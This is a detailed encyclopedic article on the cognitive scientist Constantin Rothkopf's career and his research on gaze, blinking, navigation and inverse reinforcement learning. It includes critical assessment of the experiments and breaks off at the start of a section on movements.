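# Constantin Rothkopf: career, research on human behaviour, and work on artificial intelligence

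## Education, posts and institutions

Constantin Rothkopf is a computational cognitive scientist who runs experiments on how people see, decide and move, and builds mathematical models of what they do. He is professor of the psychology of information processing at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) in Hesse, Germany, and founding director of its Centre for Cognitive Science. His main interest, according to his TU Darmstadt staff page, *Prof. Constantin A. Rothkopf, Ph.D*, is the distinction between "looking" and "seeing", and what it means for someone who uses vision to reach a goal in an ambiguous, uncertain and variable world. His group starts from the premise, set out in TU Darmstadt's *Psychology of Information Processing*, that perception, thought and action can be separated only under very restricted circumstances. Any account of what a person's eyes are doing therefore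 has to include the person's task.

The description of *ACTOR*, one of Rothkopf's projects at TU Darmstadt, opens with a person who walks round a table to the counter, slides a cup across it, pours coffee and makes a sandwich. While the person pours, their eyes move in jumps and rest in between. Each rest is called a fixation, a short period in which the eyes stay on one place and take in detail there. Before looking, the person already has a prior belief about where the cup stands, perhaps from having just put it down. A glance adds noisy evidence, and combining it with the prior belief gives a better estimate than either alone.

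Whether the glance is worth making depends on a cost function, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes and actions according to how bad they are for the person acting. A reward function is the same rule with the sign reversed. If a spill costs 10 points and pouring without looking causes one in five pours to spill, the expected cost of pouring blind is 2. If a glance costs half a point and cuts the risk to one in fifty, looking first is better, with an expected cost of 0.7. But if the glance costs 3 points, because a pan on the stove also needs watching, pouring blind is better. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, or for how likely each action should be. Reinforcement learning means learning a policy by trial and error, so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward is added up over time because some useful actions, such as fetching the bread knife,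 earn nothing until the sandwich is made. In much of his work, Rothkopf starts with what people do and infers the costs and beliefs that would explain it.

### From Rochester to Darmstadt

The fullest chronology is the *Curriculum vitae Prof. Constantin A. Rothkopf, PhD* on the site of the Center for Mind, Brain and Behavior (CMBB) of the universities of Marburg and Giessen. It begins with a bachelor's degree in imaging science, the study of how devices capture, process and display images, at the Rochester Institute of Technology in New York State (1999–2003). He seems to have begun collaborating on research before finishing the degree, since the page *Constantin A. Rothkopf* on Neurotree, a user-edited academic family tree, lists Jeff Pelz of the same institute as a collaborator from 2002.

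Rothkopf then moved to the University of Rochester, in the same city, for a doctorate, awarded in 2009 jointly in brain and cognitive sciences and in computer science. Rothkopf's mentors were Dana Ballard, a computer scientist, and Mary Hayhoe, who studies vision in everyday tasks. In the title of the thesis, *Modular models of task based visually guided behavior*, "modular" means treating a complicated activity as several simpler ones that run side by side, each with its own goal. Rothkopf later published with Hayhoe on vision in the natural world in 2010 and with Ballard on modular inverse reinforcement learning in 2013. The 2013 publication links the thesis idea to the later work on inferring goals.

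Rothkopf then moved to the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies (FIAS), where he was a postdoctoral fellow in theoretical neuroscience from 2008 to 2010. Neurotree lists Jochen Triesch as his mentor there. He also lectured at Goethe University from 2009 to 2012, and in 2010 he began leading his own group, "Beliefs, representations, and actions". The group ran until 2013 according to his CV, or 2012 according to the Darmstadt staff page. In Frankfurt he also became interested in how a nervous system acquires its skills. A paper he wrote with Triesch and two others won an award at a conference on development and learning in 2012. He and Triesch were still working together in 2017, when they and Quan Wang published a model of how people learn sequences of movements through changes in the connections between neurons. Rothkopf has been an adjunct fellow of the institute since 2013.

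In 2012 and 2013 he temporarily filled a chair as a substitute professor at the Institute of Cognitive Science in Osnabrück. In an October 2025 ProLOEWE interview, *Two scientists in the “Tiefenrausch”*, Rothkopf and the AI researcher Kristian Kersting trace their collaboration to a first conversation about research in the Tiefenrausch, a bar-café in the city. Kersting says their joint work at Darmstadt began about nine years before the interview, which would be around 2016.

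Darmstadt appointed Rothkopf in 2013 to a post equivalent to associate professor, and he has been a full professor since 2021. Most of the doctoral students who co-wrote his papers worked there. David Hoppe co-wrote the studies of when people look and blink, and one of these studies won the German Society for Cognitive Science's best paper award for 2016–2018. Dominik Straub and Matthias Schultheis, who both defended their theses in spring 2025, developed much of the mathematics for inferring from people's movements what they believe and what they are trying to minimise. Rothkopf supervised Schultheis with Heinz Koeppl, a Darmstadt colleague.

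Rothkopf was also a visiting professor at the Department of Cognitive Science of the Central European University in Budapest in 2017 and at Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute in New York in 2023. Máté Lengyel and Jonathan Kominsky of the Central European University and Daniel Wolpert and Kimberly Stachenfeld of Columbia are now his partners in the largest international project he belongs to.

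### The Centre for Cognitive Science and hessian.AI

Rothkopf has directed the Centre for Cognitive Science since its founding in 2016. According to TU Darmstadt's *About the Centre for Cognitive Science*, it brings together faculty from several disciplines to study adaptive, intelligent behaviour in humans and machines, and aims at a "computational-representational" understanding of the mind. This approach assumes that the mind works by computing over internal stand-ins for things in the world, which some of the critics discussed below deny.

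In 2017 and 2018, Rothkopf headed the committee that developed TU Darmstadt's first degrees in cognitive science. The university's *Understanding Thinking* (2019) announced a bachelor's and a master's programme, both starting that October. The university introduces them by stating the field's basic assumption, that the human mind is essentially an information processing system. The Centre now regularly trains researchers. About 70 students came to its international summer school in September 2025, and three doctoral candidates whom Rothkopf supervised or co-supervised defended their theses between May and August 2026: Inga Ibs, on strategies and explanations in sequential decisions; Fabian Kessler, on how people navigate under uncertainty; and Christina Koß, on learning in perceptual decisions. Frank Jäkel, a colleague at the Centre, also supervised Koß.

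In 2020 Rothkopf became a founding member of hessian.AI, the Hessian Center for Artificial Intelligence, and his CV lists him on its executive board from that year. The centre's profile page, *Constantin Rothkopf*, describes him as founding faculty and as spokesperson for the research area "Synergies". The centre is a network of 13 universities, according to ProLOEWE's *Twelve million euros in funding for hessian.AI*, a report on a grant from the state government. Membership is slightly unusual for a psychologist, and it gives him a formal place among the state's AI researchers in addition to his chair in psychology.

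### WhiteBox, ACTOR and the excellence clusters

WhiteBox was the first large project that Rothkopf and Kersting led together. Its aim was to make the workings of AI systems and of people easier to explain. LOEWE, the state of Hesse's research funding programme, funded the project. At the launch in January 2021, TU Darmstadt announced 4.7 million euros over four years for nine principal investigators and their teams (*WhiteBox*, 2021). The project ran for five years instead, ending on 31 December 2025.

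Kersting and Rothkopf both say that WhiteBox could hardly have started elsewhere. Kersting compares LOEWE to a local savings bank, which knows its region and decides quickly where a large international bank would not. Rothkopf says that merging AI and cognitive science was a risky idea, which they probably could not have carried out without regional money. Both were speaking to the newsletter of LOEWE, which had funded them, so some praise is to be expected. Still, the timing fits their account, since the two clusters of excellence described below, which both men credit in part to WhiteBox, began the day after it ended.

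Rothkopf is the sole leader of ACTOR. The European Research Council funded it with a Consolidator Grant, which is for researchers seven to twelve years past the doctorate. TU Darmstadt's *ERC Grant for AI-project led by TU Professor Constantin Rothkopf* (2022) put the sum at almost two million euros over five years. The council funded 313 of the 2,652 applications in that round, or about 12%. The CV dates the project 2022–2026, but the project's own page gives October 2022 to September 2027, which agrees with the five-year term.

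In ACTOR, the researchers plan to move from simple tasks to natural ones, starting with classic experiments in which a participant produces a measured response, then studying the visual control of movement and navigation, and ending with sandwich-making. At each level they want to infer four things about the individual participant: how uncertain their perception is, what they believe about the task, how they weigh its benefits against its drawbacks (including effort), and how variable their actions are. The researchers hypothesise that one framework, optimal sequential decision making under uncertainty, can cover all these tasks. This is a strong claim, because a kitchen allows so many more sequences of action than a laboratory task that success in the simple experiments is only weak evidence that the framework will work there.

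The two clusters of excellence are larger still. Germany's federal and state governments fund such clusters through a national competition, and both proposals involving Rothkopf won funding in May 2025. Both clusters started on 1 January 2026 and run for seven years. He holds a different position in each, and the sources are inconsistent about these positions.

Rothkopf is a director of The Adaptive Mind, a research cluster that studies how people adjust to changing conditions, and represents Darmstadt in it. The University of Giessen leads the cluster, with Marburg and Darmstadt as co-applicants. *The Adaptive Mind (TAM)*, from FCMH, the research campus of the central Hessian universities, names Roland Fleming and Katja Fiehler of Giessen as spokespersons, and Rothkopf and Frank Bremmer of Marburg as directors. TU Darmstadt's *Between perception and action* (2025) calls Rothkopf "spokesperson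 for the TAM cluster", but the university's press office has elsewhere described him more exactly as the cluster's spokesperson at TU Darmstadt. Part of the confusion comes from an earlier project with the same name, also led from Giessen, to which the state of Hesse gave 7.4 million euros. hessian.AI's page on that project, *The Adaptive Mind*, describes him as co-spokesperson.

The German Research Foundation's database entry for the cluster *The Adaptive Mind* lists five research themes: regulation, causality, categorisation, prediction and reciprocity. Several of the participating researchers are connected with Rothkopf's career, including Triesch from Frankfurt, Kersting, and the Darmstadt roboticist Jan Peters, a co-author since 2016. Rothkopf had also published with Bremmer and Fiehler before the cluster existed. Their joint 2023 commentary is titled *Models of vision need some action*.

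The DFG's entry for the computer science cluster *Reasonable Artificial Intelligence* lists Rothkopf as a participating researcher and Kersting, Mira Mezini and Marcus Rohrbach as spokespersons. The cluster aims to develop AI systems that learn from less data, keep learning after their initial training, and cope better with unfamiliar situations. One of its four laboratories, "Challenging AI with Cognitive Science", designs the tests the cluster will use to judge its progress. Rothkopf's background makes this laboratory the obvious place for him, but the entry does not assign researchers to laboratories.

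### The Simons collaboration and the dispute over affordances

The Simons Collaboration on Ecological Neuroscience (SCENE) is a ten-year programme that began on 1 July 2025. The Simons Foundation (2025) promised more than eight million dollars a year to six teams with 20 principal investigators, who study animals from rodents and bats to humans. Carnegie Mellon University, which has a researcher in SCENE, puts the total at 80 million dollars. TU Darmstadt reports that SCENE was the only one of 245 initial proposals to win funding, and that Rothkopf, the one investigator from a German institution, heads its "Human Team". Lengyel leads the collaboration and sits on its executive committee with Wolpert and Mackenzie Mathis. Nanthia Suthana of Duke University, another SCENE investigator, co-supervised Kessler's thesis on navigation.

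The programme studies affordances, the opportunities for action that an environment offers, as a chair offers the opportunity to sit. The Simons Foundation's *Ecological Neuroscience*, the collaboration's mission statement, presents the hypothesis that encoding affordances is among the brain's main jobs, and that the brain does not record every cause at work in its surroundings or only the stimuli that bring reward. On this view, a brain faced with a chair largely represents the possibility of sitting, without first building a complete description of the chair's surfaces and then working out what to do with it.

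The word "affordance" comes from ecological psychology, which James and Eleanor Gibson founded in the mid-twentieth century, and several current ecological psychologists object strongly to this use of it. Three of them, Luis Favela, Vicente Raja and Matthieu de Wit, were guests on an almost two-hour episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 232 How Should Neuroscience Integrate with Ecological Psychology?* (February 2026). When the host suggested that "encoding affordances" might be a contradiction in terms for an ecological psychologist, Favela agreed.

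They begin by rejecting the assumption, made by most theories of perception, that the stimulus is too poor to guide action by itself. On that assumption, light reaching the eye fits many possible scenes, so the brain has to use memory or prior beliefs to infer what is there. Gibson held that the stimulus is rich enough, provided the animal can move about. De Wit's example is a beach, where the sand is about equally coarse everywhere. An object that hides more of the sand's texture is therefore larger than one that hides less, so their relative sizes are available in the light without any calculation from stored knowledge. Ecological psychologists call such structure ecological information and say that it "specifies" features of the environment, including affordances. For them, perceiving an affordance means detecting this information, which they call direct perception.

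Raja argues that an affordance separated from ecological information is a property like any other, such as shape, which the brain must again encode and infer. The theory then still relies on an internal model, but one containing affordances instead of objects. It also still has to explain where the prior beliefs came from. Raja finds that the usual answer is evolution, with no explanation of how evolution produced them. Favela called the SCENE investigators excellent and would like to work with them, but insisted that what they are doing is not ecological neuroscience.

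The consortium published a paper about its work in the journal *Neuron* in June 2026, with all 20 investigators, including Rothkopf, as authors. *The Simons Collaboration on Ecological Neuroscience* (Angelaki, Batista and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach that studies perception, thought and action in the context of the affordances available to different agents. The investigators call a task ecological if it has three features. Perception and action must form a closed loop, in which each affects the other. The task must require a sequence of actions with a delayed reward, so that the animal has to work out which action earned it. It must also be only partly observable, so that the animal has to combine sensory inputs over time to infer what it cannot currently sense. Unlike Gibson, the investigators do not accept that all the information needed for action is directly accessible in the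 senses, and they do not share "his aversion to the concept of a representation".

Ten days later, *Some Thoughts on 'The Simons Collaboration on Ecological Neuroscience' (SCENE)* (2026), a post on the blog of the ecological psychologists Andrew Wilson and Sabrina Golonka, quoted these passages as confirmation of the complaint. The post objected to calling SCENE ecological because it applies a theory of indirect perception.

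The criticism has some force as a complaint about the name, because a reader who meets "ecological neuroscience" for the first time could easily take it for the Gibsonian kind. The charge of misunderstanding fails, because the statement in *Neuron* shows that the consortium knows what Gibson meant and has chosen to mean something else. But the word "affordance" has long been used outside Gibsonian psychology. Raja himself concedes this in an earlier episode, Brain Inspired's *BI 223 Vicente Raja* (2025), where he traces its spread through robotics and design in the late 1980s and into neuroscience in the early 2000s. He also argues there that core concepts of this sort survive because they are vague enough for people with different theories to share.

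The disagreement about perception is more serious, and here the third feature of the consortium's definition seems hard to do without. If the cup in the kitchen example is in a closed cupboard, no light from it reaches the eye. An ecological psychologist can reply, correctly, that people move and get the information by opening doors. But someone who opens the right door first has used something that was not in the light at that moment, and "memory" or "belief" seems a fair name for it. The beach example works because everything relevant is in view. Raja's question about where prior beliefs come from is a stronger challenge. Researchers can estimate a person's prior belief from behaviour, which is a large part of what Rothkopf's methods are for, but the estimate does not show how the person came to have it.

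Rothkopf had taken a position close to this argument well before SCENE. In 2016 he published *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* with Boris Belousov, Gerhard Neumann and Peters. The paper is about how people catch a ball, a favourite example for those who think that simple rules linking sight to movement can replace internal calculation. It argues that these rules are themselves solutions to a control problem. Finding that people follow them therefore shows neither that the computational description is wrong nor that the brain carries out the computation. Raja is willing to leave that last question for later. He told the podcast that he does not mind if neuroscientists end up saying that the brain represents ecological information, as long as they look for it in their daily experiments.

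## Experiments on where and when people look

When Rothkopf was a doctoral student, most experiments on gaze used still pictures. Participants looked at a photograph with no particular task to do, while a camera recorded where their eyes rested. The leading explanation was salience. On this view, the visual system maps how strongly each part of an image stands out from its surroundings, in colour or brightness for instance, and the eyes jump to the part that stands out most. A red coat in a grey crowd would draw almost anyone's gaze. The idea was also practical because a computer can calculate such a map from the picture alone, without information about what the viewer wants.

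In *Task and context determine where you look*, Rothkopf, Ballard and Hayhoe (2007) tracked people's gaze and body movements as they walked along a path in a virtual environment. The participants performed combinations of two tasks, approaching some objects and avoiding others. Neither a salience model nor randomly placed gaze predicted where they looked. Gaze was very similar across participants, and where it landed on an object depended so strongly on the task that the researchers could identify the task from the fixations. Salience cannot explain this, because an object is equally salient whether a person wants to reach it or avoid it.

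*Eye guidance in natural vision*, a later review by Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues, went further, finding that salience poorly explains many aspects of even picture viewing. Hayhoe and Ballard worked on both papers, so the review is not an independent assessment.

*The role of uncertainty and reward on eye movements* (Sullivan, Johnson and colleagues, 2012), a virtual driving study that Rothkopf co-wrote, suggested a partial explanation of how a task affects where people look. Drivers watched the speedometer more closely when its reading was uncertain, but only if speed had high priority in the task or carried an implicit reward.

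### Learning when to look

In real traffic, nobody knows how likely each event is, so nobody can calculate how well a driver chooses where and when to look. The Darmstadt experiments with David Hoppe avoided this problem by using very simple displays in which the researchers set all the probabilities. Hoppe's doctoral thesis, *Eye movements in dynamic environments* (2019), describes the experiments in detail.

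The first, published in 2016, was about timing. Two small circles were far apart on a screen, each with a dot inside that was too faint to see without looking straight at it. Once per trial, one of the dots vanished briefly, and the participant had to report which. Short disappearances lasted 0.15 seconds on average, medium ones 0.75 and long ones 1.5. Each side kept the same average duration for a block of 20 trials, and participants had to discover it themselves.

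While someone looks at the left circle for half a second, the right one goes unwatched for that half second plus the time it takes to shift gaze twice. The person misses any event that starts and ends in this gap, which usually happens with short events because only long ones nearly always outlast it. The best policy is to spend more time on the side with short events and check the other occasionally.

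Ten students took part, and Hoppe analysed the eight whose eye recordings were good enough. They began by dividing their time evenly, but within five to ten trials they were looking longer at the side with short events. With practice, detection improved in the hard blocks, where events were short, but became slightly worse in the easy ones. The decline is odd because someone who cared only about detecting events should not get worse by learning more about them.

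Hoppe and Rothkopf explained this by proposing that eye movements carry a penalty, so people accept a few misses in exchange for fewer gaze shifts. In *Computational elements of natural vision*, Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) put the penalty for one gaze shift at about 1.55% of detection probability. The full model also included people's imprecise sense of time, the variability of their fixations and a minimum time for each look. Under this model, the participants were close to optimal given these limits.

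An obvious objection to this kind of result is that any behaviour is optimal under some cost function, such as one that assigns zero cost to what the person did and a positive cost to everything else. Even a person who never moves their eyes is behaving optimally if gaze shifts take enough effort. Saying that people act optimally once their effort is counted therefore tells us something about them only if something other than the behaviour being explained limits what that effort can be. The 2016 cost function was not fixed in advance. Hoppe writes that its exact shape is unknown. He chose a bell-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, which he fitted to the participants' data.

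The design does test the model to some extent, however. The same cost had to fit all six combinations of event durations, including those in which performance rose and those in which it fell. Hoppe also fitted the model only to trials 10 to 20 of each block, after behaviour had settled. He then added a learner that updates its beliefs about the durations after each trial, with no new adjustable parameters, and the resulting curve followed the participants' progress from the first trial. That prediction could have failed, but it was not completely blind, because the simulation used the average pattern of gaze shifts at each stage, apparently the participants' own, to calculate what a learner would have seen. The sample of eight people was also small.

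*Improving saliency models' predictions of the next fixation* (Kadner, Thomas and colleagues, including Hoppe and Rothkopf, 2023) added a measured human cost of gaze shifts to existing salience models, which then better predicted where people would look next in pictures. The cost is more believable because it also helps here, outside the setting where it was measured. Rothkopf's group thus still finds salience models useful for the kind of pictures they were designed for.

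### When to blink

Blinking suits this approach because the eye needs moisture, but a blink briefly cuts off sight. In an experiment published in 2018, Hoppe, Stefan Helfmann and Rothkopf had 25 people follow a dot that moved round an invisible circle once every six seconds. Three to five times a lap, the dot turned into a cartoon face for a twentieth of a second, so a blink could easily hide it. Most of the faces appeared around one part of the circle. Participants learned only afterwards that the study was about blinking.

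Participants blinked 11.3 times a minute in the stretch where faces were likely and 20.5 times a minute elsewhere. They settled into this pattern after about 13 laps. They also blinked more just after that stretch than just before it (25.2 against 15.8 times a minute). This makes sense if they were keeping track of the faces, since each one they saw left fewer to miss in the rest of the lap.

The model gives the probability of a blink at position θ on the circle as

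P(blink at θ) ∝ 1 / [(1 − α) · cₛ + α · cₑ(θ)]

Here cₛ is the constant penalty for holding a blink back, cₑ(θ) is the chance of missing a face by blinking at that position, and α is the weight the person gives to the task. When α is near zero, blinks are spread evenly round the circle, and as α rises they shift away from the positions where the person is more likely to miss a face. A separate parameter sets the person's overall blink rate.

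This is a weaker test of optimality than the gaze experiment, because Hoppe assumed the formula instead of deriving it as the best possible way to blink. The model also allowed participants to hold false beliefs, and fitting beliefs to the data can hide a failure of the theory as easily as fitting costs can. The model fitted best if participants thought that 58% of the faces belonged to the cluster, when the true figure was 80%, and if they were unsure of the dot's position by about 30 degrees.

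The formula did predict something Hoppe had not fitted it to, the distribution of intervals between a person's blinks. The chance of a given interval follows from the chances of a blink at its start, no blink at each moment in between, and a blink at its end. Researchers have known since 1927 that this distribution has four different shapes in different people, but not why. With only the task weight and blink rate fitted to each person, the model reproduced three of the shapes. It failed on one participant, who showed the fourth and rarest shape, which is symmetrical.

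Hoppe also checked the surprising assumption that holding back a blink is equally hard however long ago the last one was. For intervals of up to ten seconds, which covered 93% of blinks, participants avoided blinking during the risky stretch just as much after a long wait as after a short one. The evidence was weaker for his conclusion that successful participants blinked more strategically and not simply less often. Detection rose with the fitted task weight (a correlation of 0.51). Its correlation with low blink rates was 0.38 and narrowly missed statistical significance, but with only 25 participants, that does little to rule out a link.

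Larger and more natural studies support the basic finding. *Attentional Modulation of Eye Blinking*, with 604 healthy participants, found that blinking adapts closely to the demands of a task. Blinking also varied with sex and age, so differences between people in Hoppe's task weight may not all come from motivation. *Blinks are strategically coupled with head movements in unconstrained natural gaze behavior* reports that people doing everyday activities hold back blinks while preparing to move, and start doing so earlier before a head movement than before an eye movement.

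### Planning two looks ahead

The 2016 and 2018 experiments left open whether people plan beyond the next look. Hoppe and Rothkopf tested this in *Multi-step planning of eye movements in visual search* (2019). They had 16 people search irregular shapes for a hidden target, which was present half the time and became visible only if the participant looked within 6.5 degrees of it. In some blocks participants had time for one look inside the shape, in others for two, and they knew which.

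Suppose a look at the centre of a long shape, slightly wider in the middle, covers half of it. A searcher who plans one fixation ahead looks at the centre first, because no other single look covers as much. That leaves a quarter of the shape at each end, too far apart for one look to cover both. The second look covers one of the ends, bringing the total to 75%.

A searcher who plans two fixations ahead compares pairs of looks. Looking first towards one end might cover only 45% of the shape, less than looking at the centre, but a second look can then cover another 45%, for a total of 90%. If there is time for only one look, the planner also chooses the centre. The planner's first fixation therefore depends on whether there will be a second, unlike that of a one-step searcher, who looks at the centre first either way.

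The researchers used both models to choose four shapes before the experiment. The models predicted the same first fixation on two of the shapes and different ones on the other two. When participants had time for a second look, they shifted their first fixation only on the two shapes where the planning model predicted a shift, and in the direction it predicted.

They did not move it quite as far as predicted, so Hoppe and Rothkopf added a cost for long gaze shifts, the blur of peripheral vision and the eyes' known tendency to stop short of their target. This looks like the kind of repair the objection warns about, but the one-step model was given the same additions and still lost. Hoppe and Rothkopf compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises adjustable numbers, and counted a difference of more than 4.6 as decisive. The full planning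 model won by 139. Even with nothing fitted, the planning model beat the fully extended one-step model by 59. No cost on the length of a gaze shift could have made the one-step model win, since the same cost applies whether or not a second look will follow. Of all the gaze experiments, this one best answers the objection.

The result is still narrow, since it covers only two looks and four shapes. Each participant saw each shape about a hundred times, so some of the apparent planning could be a good starting point learned by repetition. Hoppe and Rothkopf reply that people needed only about a minute of practice to adopt the strategy, though they average early and late trials together. The experiment also cannot show whether people decide both looks in advance or plan the second around what the first might reveal.

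Other experiments on visual search have produced evidence against optimality. Morvan and Maloney (2012), in *Human Visual Search Does Not Maximize the Post-Saccadic Probability of Identifying Targets*, showed people three objects and varied their spacing or size. The ideal strategy changed abruptly at a critical spacing or size, but none of the participants changed theirs. Nowakowska et al. treat it as known that people generally do not search very efficiently. *Inefficient Eye Movements* describes a rival model in which the searcher picks each eye movement at random from a stock of typical ones, without calculating what the next look would reveal.

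Hoppe and Rothkopf suggest that some people who seemed to search badly were planning several looks ahead, and that researchers had compared them with an ideal searcher that plans only one look ahead. That may be right for some of these studies, but it explains Morvan and Maloney's result poorly, because a good planner should presumably also have reacted to the spacing. More likely, people can plan where they look when the task is simple and the benefit is clear, but often do not bother otherwise.

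### Finding the way back

Fabian Kessler's doctorate was on navigation. *Human navigation strategies and their errors result from dynamic interactions* (Kessler, Frankenstein and Rothkopf, 2024) uses existing data from five experiments in three earlier studies by other laboratories. In these experiments, people walked to three places in turn, waited while they could not see their surroundings, and then tried to return to the first place. In some trials they could rely only on their sense of their own movement, in others mainly on landmarks, and in others on both. Sometimes the experimenters secretly rotated the landmarks so that the two kinds of information disagreed.

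The model simulates a walker with an uncertain map of its position, its heading, the landmarks and the goals. The walker plans each step to get closer to the goal while keeping effort and uncertainty down. Errors come from perception, movement and the slow decay of the map in memory. Different strategies appear without any rule for switching between them. The walker estimates its position from its own movement when no landmarks are in view, and uses a landmark to correct that estimate when one appears.

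Kessler and his co-authors set the amount of noise by hand, guided by earlier research, and kept it the same for all five experiments. This limits the freedom described in the objection. So does their finding that where the simulated walkers ended up depended little on the exact weights of the costs, although it depended heavily on the noise settings.

The simulated and real end points did not differ significantly in three of the experiments, but they did in the two with the most trials, although the amount of scatter was similar. Kessler and colleagues attribute the significant differences to the larger samples. That is plausible, but it also means that the good matches may be partly due to samples too small to detect a mismatch.

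The model more persuasively explains a mismatch reported in one of the earlier studies. That study had found that the weight people gave to landmarks and to self-motion did not match the apparent reliability of each, and concluded that people combine the two badly. When the researchers analysed the simulated walkers in the same way, they found a similar mismatch, even though the walkers are built to plan well. The mismatch is therefore not good evidence that people navigate badly.

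The simulated walkers all had the same parameter values, and they varied less than real people in how they weighed the two sources. *Uncovering persistent biases in human path integration*, a study of how people track their position from their own movement, found that individuals have lasting biases that descriptions of the whole population miss. A model of the average walker may therefore fit a group well but describe most of its members inaccurately.

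CORDIS's *Towards a computational account of natural sequential behavior*, the project report to the European Commission for October 2022 to March 2025, lists the navigation model among ACTOR's main achievements. It also covers simpler tasks, in which people asked to produce a response of a certain size tend to fall short. The report explains this as a compromise between uncertain perception, variable movement, mental effort and a wish to avoid errors. The objection is strongest here, because four factors are used to explain one bias. The report describes using the method to ask "what behavior has been optimal for". Because this assumes that the behaviour was optimal for something, the answer may describe a person usefully, but it cannot be evidence that people act optimally.

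In continuous psychophysics, participants respond to a changing stimulus without a break, whereas older experiments used many separate trials. The ACTOR team used these responses to estimate how uncertain people's perception was. This uncertainty can't be observed directly, so the team checked its estimates against those from the older kind of experiment, and they matched better than the estimates from previous analyses had.

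None of the findings in the report comes from sandwich-making, and the closest evidence from natural behaviour is research on walking over rough ground, which Rothkopf and Hayhoe review. Walkers there look about a second and a half ahead, choose paths at least five steps in advance, and take a longer route when the direct one is too uneven. The extra distance they accept depends on their leg length, which a researcher can measure without watching them walk. Researchers don't yet have a similar independent measure of what people give up when they glance at something in a kitchen. Rothkopf and Hayhoe say it is an open question whether the methods for estimating this will work on tasks that complex.

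## Inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from observed behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. If a commuter passes two bakeries every morning and nearly always stops at the further one, they probably prefer its bread. But if they stop at the nearer one about once a fortnight, a method that assumes people always do what is best for them has no good way to explain the exception. Much of Rothkopf's theoretical work removes such assumptions, although some of the later methods bring back one that an earlier method had dropped.

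The first assumption Rothkopf dropped was that people choose perfectly. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), he and Christos Dimitrakakis (then at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne) treated the problem as preference elicitation, which in statistics means inferring from someone's choices what they prefer and by how much. The observer knows how the environment responds to each action and sees what the person does, but does not see the rewards. The observer starts with a prior over possible reward functions and over how reliably the person acts on them, then updates it with Bayes' rule. The resulting posterior distribution gives the probability of each reward function given the observed behaviour.

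The link between rewards and behaviour is the soft-max rule:

P(a | s) = exp(η · Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(η · Q(s, b))

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, meaning the total reward the person can expect from taking it and choosing well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The sum runs over all available actions, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(η × its value). The inverse temperature η sets how closely choices follow values. At η = 0 the person chooses at random, and when η is large they choose the best action almost every time.

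Suppose two actions have values 2 and 1. At η = 1 the person takes the better one with probability e² / (e² + e¹), or 0.73. At η = 3 the probability is 0.95. If both values double to 4 and 2 and η halves from 1 to 0.5, the exponents are still 2 and 1, so the probability is still 0.73. An observer who sees only choices therefore cannot tell whether someone cares a great deal but chooses carelessly, or cares little and chooses carefully, and has to fix the scale by convention. This ambiguity also matters to AI developers, who use soft-max models of people when they train systems on human feedback.

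Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested their method on randomly generated mazes and other small artificial environments, with simulated demonstrators who followed the soft-max rule. They estimated the rewards from a demonstration, computed the best policy for those rewards, and scored that policy using the demonstrator's true rewards. It scored higher than the demonstrator's own policy, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. On average, three earlier methods did not outperform the demonstrator. The improvement is possible because someone who takes the wrong turning 27% of the time still shows where they want to go by turning the right way the other 73%.

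The test favoured the method because the demonstrators made exactly the kind of mistake it assumes. Under the soft-max rule, mistakes are random, and those that lose more reward are rarer. But people also make consistent mistakes. A commuter who wrongly believes that the nearer bakery opens at nine will walk past it every day at eight, and the method will infer a strong preference for the further one.

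A second paper, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011), dropped the assumption that all demonstrations share one reward function. Each person or task has its own reward function, drawn from a common distribution that the observer also estimates. What the observer learns from ten people therefore helps it infer the goals of an eleventh, even if their goals differ. In simulations with one 50-step demonstration per task, this method worked better than the single-reward method, which got worse as the number of different tasks rose. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also made each reward function sum to 1, which solves the problem of scale.

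The same paper calls a fixed form such as soft-max "rather awkward and hard to justify". It instead places a prior on how far the person's policy falls short of the best possible one. For each candidate reward function, the observer works out how much reward the observed policy would lose, and gives more weight to the functions under which that loss is plausible. The prior doesn't specify which mistakes the person makes, only how much reward they lose in total. This seems a better starting point than soft-max, but soft-max is easier to compute with, and Rothkopf's later co-authors kept using it.

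### Splitting behaviour into sub-tasks

Both 2011 methods need the value of every action in every situation, and ordinary life has far too many situations for that. For example, a walker may have to follow a path, avoid obstacles and collect targets. If the path, obstacles and targets can each take 100 positions relative to the walker, there are a million combinations. In *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, Rothkopf and Ballard (2013) returned to the modular idea of Rothkopf's thesis. Each sub-task, or module, has its own action values for only 100 situations, and the walker adds up the values from all the modules to choose a direction. The observer then only has to estimate how much weight the walker gives to each module.

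The 2013 demonstration used a simulated walker that considered only the nearest object of each kind. Ballard and Hayhoe's group, with Rothkopf as a co-author, then applied the method to people. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) analysed 25 students walking through a virtual room with a path, blue spheres to collect and red cubes to avoid. Depending on the instructions, only the path mattered, or the path and one kind of object, or everything.

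For each module the researchers estimated a reward and a discount factor, which sets how quickly an object's value falls with distance. A target with a reward of 1 that is two steps away has a value of 0.81 if the discount factor is 0.9, but only 0.25 if it is 0.5. They fitted both to three of each student's four walks under each instruction and predicted the fourth, in which the objects were in new places.

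The estimated rewards matched the instructions, though the students gave obstacles some weight even when told only to follow the path. Weights estimated from simpler tasks also closely matched those from the full one. Combining the estimates from the path-and-obstacle and path-and-target walks gave relative weights of 0.18 for targets, 0.42 for obstacles and 0.41 for the path, compared with 0.18, 0.42 and 0.40 from walks with all three tasks. This is good evidence that the weights describe something stable about the students, at least in this room.

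It is harder to credit the weights for the model's predictions of individual steps. In the full task, the model's predicted direction differed from the student's by 28 degrees on average, compared with 51 degrees for a method that did not split the task up. But a modular model that gave every relevant module a reward of 1 (or −1 for obstacles) and estimated only the discount factors was off by 30 degrees, and it did as well as the full model when only the path mattered. Most of the improvement therefore came from the modules and the discount factors. However, the simplified model relied on the task instructions, which a researcher would not have for an ordinary walk.

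### From choices to movements

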